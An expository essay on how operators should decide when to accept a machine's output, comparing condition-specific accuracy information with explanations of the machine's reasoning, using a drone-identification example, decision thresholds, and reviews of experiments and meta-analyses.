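# Telling operators where a machine performs well or badly: knowledge of conditions versus explanations of its reasoning

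## The operator's decision and the two kinds of knowledge

A human-machine team consists of one or more people and one or more machines that share a task. Examples are a pilot with an autopilot, a radiologist with software that marks suspicious spots on a scan, and a driver with a lane-keeping system. Where mistakes are serious, a person, called the operator, usually makes the final decision and can accept, correct or override what the machine proposes. The operator has to make this choice for every new case, sometimes within seconds. Because no such machine is always right, the team's results depend a good deal on how well the operator judges when to accept its proposals.

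Researchers and designers offer operators two different kinds of help. One is an explanation of how the machine reached its output, such as which parts of an image influenced it most or which rule it applied. The other is a record of how often the machine is right, and under what conditions. Both are often called "transparency", but an operator can have either without the other.

Suppose a surveillance drone's software identifies the type of vehicle in its camera picture, such as a tank, truck, bus or ambulance. On a foggy road, it labels a vehicle a tank. The operator can accept the label and report a tank, check it by flying the drone lower or calling up a second sensor, or override it with her own judgement. Checking and overriding both take time, during which she isn't watching the other vehicles. She needs to know whether fog affects the software's accuracy, and by how much.

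### Reliance, trust and mental models

Reliance is acting on the machine's output. Overreliance is acting on it when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that much later work builds on, gives cases of both. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

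Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Trust is the expectation that the machine will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. An operator may trust a system but lack the time to switch it on, or doubt it but use it anyway because she doubts herself more.

In their account, trust is appropriate to the extent that it has calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between trust and what the machine can actually do. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment, including changes in the machine's capability as the situation changes. Calibrated trust in the useful sense rises and falls with the machine's actual reliability, so a match on average is not enough. Suppose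 the drone's software is right 80% of the time overall, and the operator trusts it to that degree in all weather. Her trust is right on average but has no resolution. If the software is excellent in sunshine and hopeless in fog, she trusts it too little in sunshine and too much in fog.

At a 2019 panel of the US National Academies' *Explainable AI, System Transparency, and Human Machine Teaming*, Robert Hoffman of the Florida Institute of Human and Machine Cognition objected to the metaphor of "calibration" because it suggests a single state settling on one point of a scale. He argued that people hold a shifting mixture of justified and unjustified trust and mistrust in a machine's various functions. His objection counts against questionnaires that ask for one trust score, but much less against the idea that reliance should follow conditions, which one score could not capture anyway.

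An operator's expectations of a machine come from her mental model of it, which is her picture of what it does and when it fails. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's report on research needs for mainly military teams, distinguishes this fairly stable picture from a situation model, which a person has to update from moment to moment. The drone operator needs the mental model to know that the software does badly in fog, and the situation model to know that there is fog over the road now. She may build the mental model from training, documents or experience. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) likens building it to getting to know a new colleague, and argues that explanation techniques might support the process but cannot make up the whole process.

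### The error boundary

For reliance, the most important part of the operator's mental model is their idea of where the machine goes wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines a machine's error boundary as a function that assigns "true" to every input on which the output is correct and "false" to every other input.

Bansal and colleagues warn against confusing the error boundary with the decision boundary, the line at which the machine's output changes from one label to another. In the drone's software, one decision boundary separates pictures labeled "tank" from pictures labeled "truck", and a turret may move a picture across it. If the software labels both a truck in clear air and a tank in fog "truck", the two pictures are on the same side of the decision boundary but on opposite sides of the error boundary, because only the first label is correct. An operator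 could know exactly which features lead to the label "truck" and still not know that the software mistakes tanks for trucks in fog.

The operator's version of the error boundary is also a function, but its input is what she can see, which may differ from the machine's input. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who knows whether a patient takes his medicine, while the software has the latest trends in his physiological state. Similarly, the drone operator thinks in terms of weather and distance, while the software works on pixels. The boundary will usually look blurred to her because she sees it in her own terms. In fog, for example, the software is mostly wrong but occasionally right, for no reason she can see. How well people learn such boundaries has to be tested by experiment, and it depends heavily on how simple and sharp the boundary is.

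### Explanation, performance and context

Three sorts of information could appear on the drone operator's screen. An internal explanation describes how the machine reached an output, or how it reaches outputs in general, such as a coloured overlay marking the pixels that counted most towards the label "tank". Performance information covers how often the machine is right, overall or under stated conditions, such as "in fog, one label in five is correct". Task context describes the situation itself, such as "visibility at the road: 200 metres", with or without a statement of how low visibility affects the software.

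Writers use the word "context" for both of the last two, which makes the literature easy to misread. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) uses it to mean properties of the decision task and its environment. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), volunteers decided whether to land a probe on Mars, and the context was a set of screens with satellite positions, dust storms and the angle of entry. This was task context in the strict sense, because the experimenters did not tell the volunteers which condition made the computer's advice fail, and they had to work that out for themselves.

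Lee and See also use "context" for the surroundings of the work, including the organisation and the culture. They point out that weather can degrade automation, and that appropriate trust depends on the operator understanding how context affects capability. They therefore advise designers to "show how past performance depends on situations", which requires performance information as well as a view of the surroundings. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) calls much the same thing "behavior descriptions", meaning details of how an AI performs on subgroups of cases.

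The distinction matters in practice because someone who reads that "context" helps operators might install a weather display when the finding was about accuracy figures by weather, or the reverse. Task context may also let operators judge the machine's answer directly, without knowing how reliable the machine is. The organisers of the 2019 National Academies panel mentioned successful tools that had opaque algorithms but showed users enough of the context around a proposed solution to assess its quality themselves.

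### When to accept

How good does a machine have to be before an operator should accept its output? Suppose that accepting a correct output gains an amount G, that accepting a wrong one loses an amount L, and that doing the task oneself is worth 0 once the effort has been paid for. If the machine has probability p of being right in the case at hand, accepting is worth on average

p × G − (1 − p) × L.

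This is positive exactly when p is greater than L / (G + L). Below that threshold, the operator does better by doing the job herself.

Bansal and colleagues used payoffs of this form in *Beyond Accuracy*. Online workers decided whether to accept a program's verdict on objects on an assembly line. They gained 4 cents for accepting a correct verdict, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they did the computation instead. The threshold is 16 / (4 + 16), or 0.8. The large penalty imitates high-stakes work, where one mistake can wipe out the benefit of several successes.

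We can apply those payoffs to the drone example, using invented accuracy figures. Four in five cases occur in clear weather, when the software is right 95% of the time. The rest occur in fog, when it is right 20% of the time.

| Weather | Share of cases | Labels correct | Average result of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 95% | gain of 3 cents |
| Fog | 20% | 20% | loss of 12 cents |
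| All cases | 100% | 80% | 0 |

An operator who always accepts earns nothing, because the losses in fog cancel the profit from clear weather. An operator who accepts in clear weather and does the work herself in fog earns 3 cents on four cases in five, or 2.4 cents a case on average. Both use the same software, but the second earns more because she knows it performs badly in fog.

The overall figure of 80% does not show this, because it describes neither kind of day. It is also exactly the threshold, so an operator who knows nothing else has no reason to prefer accepting labels to refusing them. Telling her to trust the software more, or to trust it less, would not help, because she earns 0 on average whatever share of labels she accepts at random. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) splits an operator's shortfall into reliance loss, which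 comes from accepting the machine's output too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from accepting it in the wrong cases. Accepting a random 80% of labels involves the same amount of reliance as accepting the 80% that come in clear weather, so the 2.4-cent difference between them is all discrimination loss.

Guo and colleagues also object to the usual practice of calling every accepted error overreliance, because it doesn't separate a false belief about how often the machine is right from a poor choice given what the operator knew. On clear days, about one in twenty of the labels the drone operator accepts will be wrong. By the usual definition she overrelies each time, even though accepting the label was the better choice given what she knew.

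To earn her 2.4 cents, she needs to recognize fog and know roughly how accurate the software is in each condition. She would act the same way if its accuracy in fog were 10% or 60%, since both are below 80%. She doesn't need an explanation of the software's reasoning, or to know whether fog blurs the turret's outline, washes out the contrast, or was missing from the training pictures. If she mistakes one foggy case in four for a clear one, her earnings drop from 2.4 cents to 1.8. If a software update raises the accuracy in fog to 90% and nobody tells her, she will keep refusing labels that would have earned her 2 cents each.

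The threshold rises with the penalty for a wrong label. If a wrong label costs 96 cents instead of 16, perhaps because it could lead to a strike, the machine has to be right more than 96% of the time, and the software is no longer accurate enough even in sunshine. An instruction such as "reliable in clear weather" is therefore incomplete, because it depends on an unstated threshold that its writer may have set with a different mission in mind.

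The simple rule also assumes an operator whose own work always yields the same result. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, drop that assumption. In their version a correct final decision is worth 1 and a wrong one costs β. A person who does the task alone spends effort worth λ and succeeds with probability a. She should accept when the machine's chance of being right is at least

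a − λ / (1 + β).

The assembly-line payoffs are the special case in which the person never errs (a = 1), her effort uses up the whole reward (λ = 1) and β is 4, which gives a threshold of 0.8 again. If the fog also hampers the drone operator, so that she identifies only 30% of vehicles correctly, the threshold falls to 0.1 and the software's 20% accuracy exceeds it. Both options lose on average, and reporting nothing would be better than either if the mission allows it. To choose well, the operator therefore needs to know how a condition affects her own performance as well as the machine's.

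The same work argues that if operators ignore the machine wherever it is unsure, its accuracy in those regions is wasted, so a less accurate machine that does better where people accept its advice could help the team more. On a dataset built to show the effect, retraining a simple classifier for team payoff cut its accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised the payoff for a simulated operator from 0.593 to 0.654. On four real datasets, from lending, credit risk, criminal justice and hospital care, retraining lowered the payoff measured in the same way. These results make the retraining method look less convincing, but they don't undermine the argument against judging a machine by its average accuracy.

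### The case for each kind of knowledge

*Human-AI Teaming* divides what an operator should be able to see into display transparency and explainability. Display transparency provides a real-time understanding of what the AI system is doing, while explainability provides, in retrospect, the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation. The report expects operators in fast, time-constrained settings to decide mainly from the real-time display, and explanations mostly to improve their mental models for the next occasion. When people have time to read and understand an explanation, both the display and the explanation may directly affect the decision.

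The National Academies say a transparent system should reveal both its goals, plans and reasoning and its limitations, confidence and ability to handle the current situation. The committee calls for particular attention to helping people recognise when a system is at or near the limits of its performance, especially when the system cannot detect this itself. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, had similarly said at the 2019 panel that operators need to know what the automation is doing and why, what it will do next, and whether it can cope with present and coming conditions or they have to intervene.

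A 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues, which the committee cites, gives some support to both sides. People could follow or reject a software agent's advice, and the experiment added information to the agent's display in steps. Adding the agent's reasoning raised correct use of the advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Then adding the agent's uncertainty raised correct use by only 2% more but correct rejection by another 14%. Uncertainty bears on when to reject advice, as does a record of accuracy by condition, though the two are not the same.

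An operator can apply performance information such as "not in fog" in a second. By contrast, Bansal and colleagues observe in *Beyond Accuracy* that inspecting an explanation may take as long as solving the task from scratch, and that some explanations describe how a system works without making clear when it will fail. The National Academies add that explanations can increase trust, and with it the risk of overreliance, even when they contain no substantive new information.

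However, a record of past accuracy covers only the conditions that somebody thought to test. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) describes military AI as brittle because it performs very well on data that resemble its training set but tends to falter in new environments. It also argues that leaders and operators need to understand why a system makes a recommendation, especially when the stakes are high. This could help with reliance because, according to Lee and See, people can estimate performance from an understanding of the underlying process, just as they can infer something about the process from watching performance. An operator who knows that the software looks for a vehicle's hot engine can guess that it will miss a vehicle that has stood cold all night, even if no test report mentions cold engines.

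Even under tested conditions, an operator who relies on the record misses some of the possible gain. In the drone example, she would earn 3.2 cents a case if she could spot every error, but knowing the weather gets her only 2.4. Most of the difference comes from the 5% of clear-weather labels that are wrong, which she can't identify from the weather. An overlay showing that the software had focused on a shadow beside the vehicle might let her identify such an error.

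Accuracy figures also leave out anything that was not counted. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) separates capability, whether a system can do a task at all, from reliability, whether it can be expected to do the task at all times and under varied conditions. He then imagines a targeting system that has both and dependably finds and hits enemy vehicles, but takes no account of nearby civilians. A table of its hit rates by weather could be accurate and still not show this. To discover it, someone has to ask what the system takes into account, which is a question about how it works.

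Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that, in a single case, an explanation derived only from the input and the machine's output has no value for an ideal decision-maker who already has both, because it adds no information to them. Real people miss things in a video frame or an X-ray, so an explanation may still help by pointing them out. But the proof also assumes that the ideal decision-maker knows exactly how inputs and outputs relate to the truth, which amounts to complete performance information for every condition. No operator has that, and she cannot work out how reliable the software is in fog from one foggy picture and one label, so somebody has to have tested it in those conditions.

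## What explanations of a machine's reasoning tell an operator

An operator who has to accept or reject a single label usually gets an explanation of that label, not of the machine in general. Often the machine is a neural network with millions of internal numbers that nobody can read directly, so a separate program produces the explanation by probing the machine from outside. Other machines follow rules short enough for a person to read, and language models can write out their reasoning in prose.

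### Ways of making an explanation

A feature attribution gives every input a number for its part in the output. In a picture, the inputs are usually patches of pixels, and the numbers become a coloured overlay. LIME, a method from 2016, gets these numbers by trial. It hides patches at random to make many altered copies of the picture, runs the original software on each copy and records the scores. Then it fits a much simpler model to the scores, usually a sum with one coefficient per patch. In symbols, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

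Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z runs over the altered copies, f(z) is the software's score for a copy, and w(z) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. An extra penalty keeps the number of patches in g small. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

SHAP, introduced in 2017, divides a single prediction among the inputs, using a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a team's earnings among its members. It adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much each changes the prediction, repeats this for every possible order, and averages the changes for each input. The shares add up exactly to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, which is usually the average prediction. With many inputs there are too many orders to try, so SHAP estimates the averages or uses shortcuts.

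Suppose the drone's software looks for only two features, a turret-like outline and tracks, and scores pictures for "tank" as follows.

| Features in the picture | Score for "tank" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Outline only | 40 |
| Tracks only | 30 |
| Both | 90 |

For a picture with both features, SHAP divides 80 points between them, using the empty picture as the baseline. If the outline comes first, it adds 30 points and the tracks then add 50. If the tracks come first, they add 20 and the outline then adds 60. Averaging over the two orders gives the outline 45 points and the tracks 35.

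LIME gives the same 45 and 35 if all four pictures count equally. But its model then predicts a score of 82.5 for the full picture instead of 90, because a plain sum cannot capture the extra effect of the two features together. With weights of 4 for the full picture, 2 for each picture with one feature and 1 for the empty picture, the coefficients become 50 and 40. Both pairs are legitimate summaries of how the software behaves around one picture, but they depend partly on settings that the operator never sees.

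*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) describes two other common forms of explanation. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the output ("without the tracks, the label would have been truck"). An example-based explanation shows similar cases from the machine's data.

A decision tree is a policy written as a set of questions that leads to an action. A robot that helps to build a house might first check whether the builder is short of planks, then whether there is wood in the chest. If both answers are yes, it makes planks, and if only the first is yes, it cuts wood. Anyone can work out what the robot will do by reading the tree, as long as the tree is small. The explanation is exact because the tree is the program that runs. Engineers can also train a tree to imitate a neural network, but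 then the explanation is only as accurate as the imitation.

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it. Reasoning that the model writes before the answer can therefore influence it, while a justification written afterwards cannot. Neither is a record of the calculation inside the network that picks each word, so the model may have used a cue that its written steps never mention.

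### A correct explanation of a wrong label

Suppose the drone films two vehicles, a tank in clear air and a truck in fog. The tarpaulin over the truck's load looks like a turret, and the ruts beside the truck look like tracks. The software detects a turret outline and tracks in both pictures, so it gives each a score of 90 and labels each a tank. SHAP assigns 45 points to the outline and 35 to the tracks in both cases.

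These figures describe the software exactly, but they are the same whether the label is correct or wrong, because neither SHAP nor LIME uses information about what the vehicle really is.

The overlay may still be useful because it marks the patch that the software labelled a turret, and an operator who recognises a tarpaulin there can reject the label. If the fog hides the tarpaulin from her too, she has only a high score and a plausible reason for it.

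### Effects on people's decisions

Explanations added little to a machine's advice in Haag's meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of studies from 27 articles on classification tasks. People who got advice with explanations performed better than people who got no help (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who got the same advice without explanations (7,706 participants). The second comparison is more useful for judging explanations, because the gain over no help may be due to the advice. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so even the small addition may be an overestimate. The type of explanation (attribution, counterfactual or example) made no significant difference.

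A large experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, suggests why the average is so small. They had noticed that in earlier studies reporting a benefit from explanations, the machine alone did better than the person and machine together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the machine 87% and the team 75%. When the machine is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise the team's score, whether or not they understand its reasoning.

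Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and machine were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers and analysed about 100 in each condition. Some judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative, with help from a classifier that was right on 84% of them. Others answered 20 questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), an exam in logical reasoning, with help from a model that was right on 65%. One group saw the machine's answer and a confidence score, and others saw an explanation as well. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a set of words highlighted by LIME. After every item the workers learned whether they had been right, and they earned a bonus for beating the machine's accuracy.

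On beer reviews, unaided workers were right 82% of the time. Workers who saw the machine's answer and confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted reasons for the answer reached 88%. On all three tasks, workers helped by the machine were more accurate than either the workers or the machine alone, but adding explanations to the confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. Explaining the machine's answer tended to raise accuracy when the machine was right. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, it also lowered accuracy when the machine was wrong, so the net change was minimal.

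The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for the second most likely answer, either always or only when the machine's confidence was low. Workers then agreed less often with doubtful answers, but their accuracy did not rise significantly, perhaps because a worker who doubts the machine still has to find the right answer. In a sample of written comments, 42% of workers who had seen explanations mentioned using them, but only 5% described using them to check the machine's reasoning.

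The same pattern also appeared with explanations from language models. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people relied on the machine more when its predictions came with explanations, but much of the increase came from cases where the machine was wrong, and people's accuracy hardly changed. People who saw only the prediction were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones, and the most persuasive explanations slowed decisions considerably.

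Two wider meta-analyses seem to disagree about explanations. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either result.

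Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the data. Across 420 papers, human–AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams again did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35). This time, teams gained more over people alone in studies where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

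That is the best recent evidence in favour of explanations, but it comes from comparing different studies, which may have differed in other ways too. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of characteristics they tested. Explanations could also produce gains over people alone simply by making people agree more with a machine that was better than they were. And a chatbot's explanation may contain facts about the task, which would help the reader even if they revealed nothing about the chatbot.

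*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) offers another reason for the disappointing averages. It re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis, only ten of which included conditions where people learned the right answer after each case. Typically, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session without finding out how the machine had done. When people got explanations but no such feedback, teams did clearly worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.31). When they got both, the estimate was 0.3, though the uncertainty range was −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback made no detectable difference in studies without explanations.

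If this is right, explanations become useful once an operator can learn which stated reasons tend to accompany correct outputs. She would then be gathering performance information herself, one case at a time. But none of the 74 studies varied only the feedback, so the difference may have other causes. The experiment with reviews and LSAT questions also counts against a strong general effect of feedback, because its workers got feedback after every item and adding explanations to the confidence score still made no significant difference.

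### Knowing how a writing assistant works

A defender of explanations could answer that highlighted words are a poor substitute for understanding the whole system. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that understanding in *From Use to Oversight*. They asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a cover letter with an assistant that suggested sentences on request. Half first watched a four-minute video on how to use it. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it worked, including how a language model proposes likely continuations and how the system filters them. The experimenters put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions, and expected people who knew how the assistant worked to let fewer through.

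The longer video improved people's scores on questions about how the system worked, but their letters contained more language errors per word, a medium-sized difference (0.67 on a scale like Hedges' g). Of the suggestions they accepted, 22.6% were faulty, against 14.6% in the other group, although that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.084). They also tended to rate the assistant as easier to use. Rismani and colleagues cautiously suggest that the explanation made the system seem more competent and so encouraged overtrust.

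Their caution is justified. Only 42% of the group with the longer video were native English speakers, against 67% of the other group, and once the researchers adjusted for this, the differences in accepting faulty suggestions were no longer significant. In a pilot with eight people, the difference had run the other way. The two groups' letters were equally good in relevance, clarity and tone. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that understanding the mechanism didn't help than that it did harm.

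The shorter video explained only how to operate the assistant, so the experiment also didn't test performance information. The mistakes came from an extra step in which the model rewrote two suggestions badly, so knowing how it normally produces and filters sentences gave participants no warning of them. If participants had been told in one sentence that two suggestions in five contain an error, they would have been warned. Even without that warning, all the participants noticed the mistakes, and both groups accepted faulty suggestions far less often than the 40% expected from choosing at random.

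### When the operator can check the reason

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, propose a simple account of the mixed results. They argue that an explanation is useful only as far as it lets a person verify that the output is correct. Suppose software advises against sending a convoy over a bridge and marks a weight-limit sign in the picture. The operator can read the sign in a second. If the software labels a vehicle hostile because of how the vehicle moved over the past hour, she would have to review an hour of video to check. Fok and Weld think most tasks are more like the second case, and that no method of explanation can change this.

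The book reviews in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues fit this account. Most of the machine's mistakes were on reviews that people judged correctly on their own, and explaining its answer raised accuracy on those mistakes by 5% compared with showing only its confidence score. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, the same kind of explanation lowered accuracy on the machine's mistakes. The 2024 meta-analysis found that teams did better than either partner alone when the person was better (g = 0.46), but worse than the machine alone when the machine was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. Their results for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* support this less, because teams beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger partner, but not when the person was.

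If explanations help mainly when people can check the reasons given, specialists looking at images should be among those who gain most. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a study in which 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with plain AI predictions and with predictions plus explanations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on diseased and healthy cases, was 79.9% with plain predictions, which are the right baseline for judging explanations, and 82.7% with explanations. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.013), but not everyone shared in it. With explanations, 34 of the dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

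A broader review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found that 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnosis and four reported no change. These results look more favourable than Haag's small average, but most of the studies compared doctors before and after they got help, and some of the help included more than an explanation. For example, explanations were only part of the AI assistance behind one reported rise in neurosurgical diagnosis, from 82.5% to 88.5%. In another study, emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses. The value of explanations probably varies with the task, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also concludes. The dermatologists' result is good evidence for tasks where an expert can see what the explanation refers to.

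### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An explanation is faithful if it matches the computation that produced the output. The small tree that runs a robot is faithful because it is itself the computation. SHAP's shares add up exactly, but they depend on the choice of baseline. LIME's simple model may fit the software badly, as in the tank example, where it was 7.5 points off. Nothing ensures that a language model's prose matches its computation. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* asserts that most explanation methods, including written rationales, make a system look more interpretable than it is.

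Testers can partly check whether an explanation is faithful by changing what it says matters. If an overlay correctly marks certain image patches as decisive, hiding them should change the score. If a language model's written steps matter to its answer, altering one of them should sometimes change the answer. An operator in the middle of a task can't run either test and is unlikely to spot an unfaithful explanation by reading it.

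The LSAT part of the experiment by Bansal and colleagues happens to show this. No automatic method could explain the model's answers well enough, so one of the researchers wrote the explanations based on an exam preparation book, including arguments for the wrong options. None of these arguments reflected how the model had chosen. Yet, like LIME's highlights on the beer reviews, they lowered people's accuracy when the model was wrong. Workers tended to rate human-written explanations as more useful, although they did not decide any better with them. In the pilot study, however, highlights that did not seem to match the machine's behaviour confused some workers, so people do notice some mismatches.

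How much it matters that an explanation is unfaithful depends on how the operator uses it. If it points her to a weight-limit sign and she reads the sign, it doesn't matter whether the software used the sign. Similarly, a valid argument for an LSAT answer is valid however the model arrived at the answer. But if she uses the explanation to predict what the machine will do next time, perhaps in untested conditions, an unfaithful one will mislead her.

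### Finding faults before use

Developers looking for faults are in a better position than operators because they have time, they can examine many cases, and one discovery can improve every later output. Bansal and colleagues cite a generalised additive model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. This type of model adds up a separate contribution from each input, so doctors could inspect what it had learned. They noticed that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. The usual explanation is that patients with asthma had received more intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have endangered these patients.

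Test results might not have revealed this. If asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care, the model would have predicted their survival correctly and its accuracy would have looked fine. An internal explanation can therefore reveal a fault that a performance record does not. Here again, people had to check the stated reason against what they knew of the world, in this case that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia. The check worked partly because explanations of this kind of model show how it actually makes its predictions. Less direct explanations can mislead developers too. Bansal and colleagues mention research in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much when deciding whether to deploy them.

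### Predicting a teammate's next move

In some teams the person acts alongside the machine instead of accepting or rejecting what it proposes. She needs to know what it will do next so that they don't duplicate work or wait for each other. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) studied this in the video game Minecraft, where a person and a software robot built a house together. The robot gathered materials and made parts, but only the person could build. The robot used one small decision tree to infer what the person was doing and another to choose its own action.

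In a first experiment, 48 people watched recorded play and answered questions every two minutes. They saw no explanation, a short phrase taken from the tree's current result, or the whole tree with the active branch highlighted. Both kinds of explanation helped them understand what the robot was doing and why, but only the full tree significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next.

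In a second experiment, 30 people built the house with the robot against the clock. The slower players finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the full tree did not speed them up. The faster players took longer with explanations, and longer with both trees on the display than with only the one that chose the robot's actions. Paleja and colleagues think that skilled players could already anticipate a cooperative robot and that reading about it distracted them. They split the players into 17 experts and 13 novices only after seeing their building times, so the difference between the groups needs confirming with more people. Although the full tree made neither group faster, both rated the robot with it as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot with no explanation.

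Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, put this trade-off into mathematical form. They worked with explanations of what a software agent is trying to achieve, expressed as the reward it gets in different situations. A full account lists the reward for every combination of features, and a simpler one groups similar situations together. Their method chooses the grouping Z that maximises

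I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z)

where X is the detailed features and Y is the reward. The first term measures how much the grouping reveals about the reward, and the second how much detail a person has to take in. The number β sets how heavily that detail counts, so a designer would raise it for a busy operator. In experiments on two tasks, people reported a higher workload with more complex explanations and understood the agent's goals better when the grouping lost less information about the reward. On a measure based on how the agent should behave, however, the link with understanding appeared only in the task with simpler pictures.

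## Experiments that compare context with explanation

Most experiments on explanations compare them with no explanation, so a designer cannot learn from them whether the same screen space would be better used to describe the conditions. In 2024, Srivastava and Feigh directly compared explanations with descriptions of the conditions. Their experiment was the last of four built on the same simulated Mars landing, and it reused data from the earlier ones.

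### The Mars landing experiment

Online volunteers played the commander of a spacecraft in orbit around Mars who had to land a probe. In each of ten rounds, a computer proposed a flight path, and six charts described it: speed against altitude; heating rate, total heat load and acceleration over time; the landing position; and confidence in the landing. Shading marked safe, risky and dangerous values. The volunteer first decided alone whether to land or abort. Then the computer gave its verdict, and the volunteer made the final decision. There was no time limit.

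The computer's verdicts were scripted to be right 60% of the time and wrong in particular weather conditions. The volunteers were not told which conditions these were. The script was meant to imitate software that works well on familiar data but fails on noisy or unfamiliar data.

The experiment had 180 participants in four groups. The baseline group saw only the charts and the verdict. The context group first looked at three screens, on navigation satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry, and judged whether conditions were safe enough for a landing. The explanation group got one sentence with each verdict, for example that the heating looked risky and the acceleration and landing figures looked particularly bad. The fourth group got both the screens and the sentence.

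Volunteers made the right final decision about 70% of the time without any aid and about 80% of the time with any of the aids. Always obeying the computer would have been right 60% of the time. The improvement with each aid was statistically significant, but the aids did not differ significantly from one another, and getting both was no better than getting one.

Both kinds of help made the task more mentally demanding. Ratings of trust in the computer stayed near 1 on a scale from −3 to 3, with no significant differences. The aids also took time, although most of the extra time came from a separate exercise in which some volunteers had to grade every chart as good, bad or maybe. (The paper puts the unaided time at roughly three seconds a round, which is hard to believe for six charts and two decisions.)

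Srivastava and Feigh did find one difference between the aids. People who got only an explanation changed their first decision to match the computer's verdict slightly more often. Srivastava and Feigh conclude that context does more than explanation to prevent overreliance.

### How firm the result is

Similar scores do not establish that the two aids are equally good. If the groups were the same size, with 45 people in each and ten decisions per person, the difference between two aids would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way from chance alone. The experiment could easily have missed an advantage of a few points for context or for explanation.

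Srivastava and Feigh reused the baseline and context groups from their earlier experiments and recruited only the two explanation groups anew, so participants were not randomly assigned to receive context or an explanation. The recruitment website and landing scenarios were the same, but if the later participants happened to be more careful, any resulting improvement would look like an effect of explanation. Comparing context with the baseline, or an explanation alone with an explanation plus context, avoids this problem because each comparison stays within one round of recruitment. Adding context to an explanation made no significant difference to accuracy.

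The evidence on deference is weaker than the reported p value suggests. The paper gives the p value, the probability of differences at least this large if the aids had no effect, as below 0.0001, but the reported test statistic, F(3,172) = 3.469, corresponds to a p value of about 0.02. That would still usually count as significant, but the test shows only whether the four groups differ somewhere, and the difference could lie between the baseline and the rest. The paper reports no separate test of explanation against context on this measure. The analysis of accuracy contains a smaller error. The text says that only the type of aid mattered, but the table also shows a significant effect of grading the charts (p = 0.014).

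The deference measure also misses any help that context gives with a volunteer's first decision, because it counts only changes of mind toward the computer's verdict. Context came before the first decision and could improve it, while the explanation came afterwards, with the verdict, and could help only by changing it. Suppose two volunteers face a landing that they should abort, and the computer correctly says so. The first has seen a dust storm over the landing site and chooses to abort. The second chooses to land, reads that the heating looks risky, checks the heating chart and changes her mind. Both end up right, but only the second counts as having deferred to the computer.

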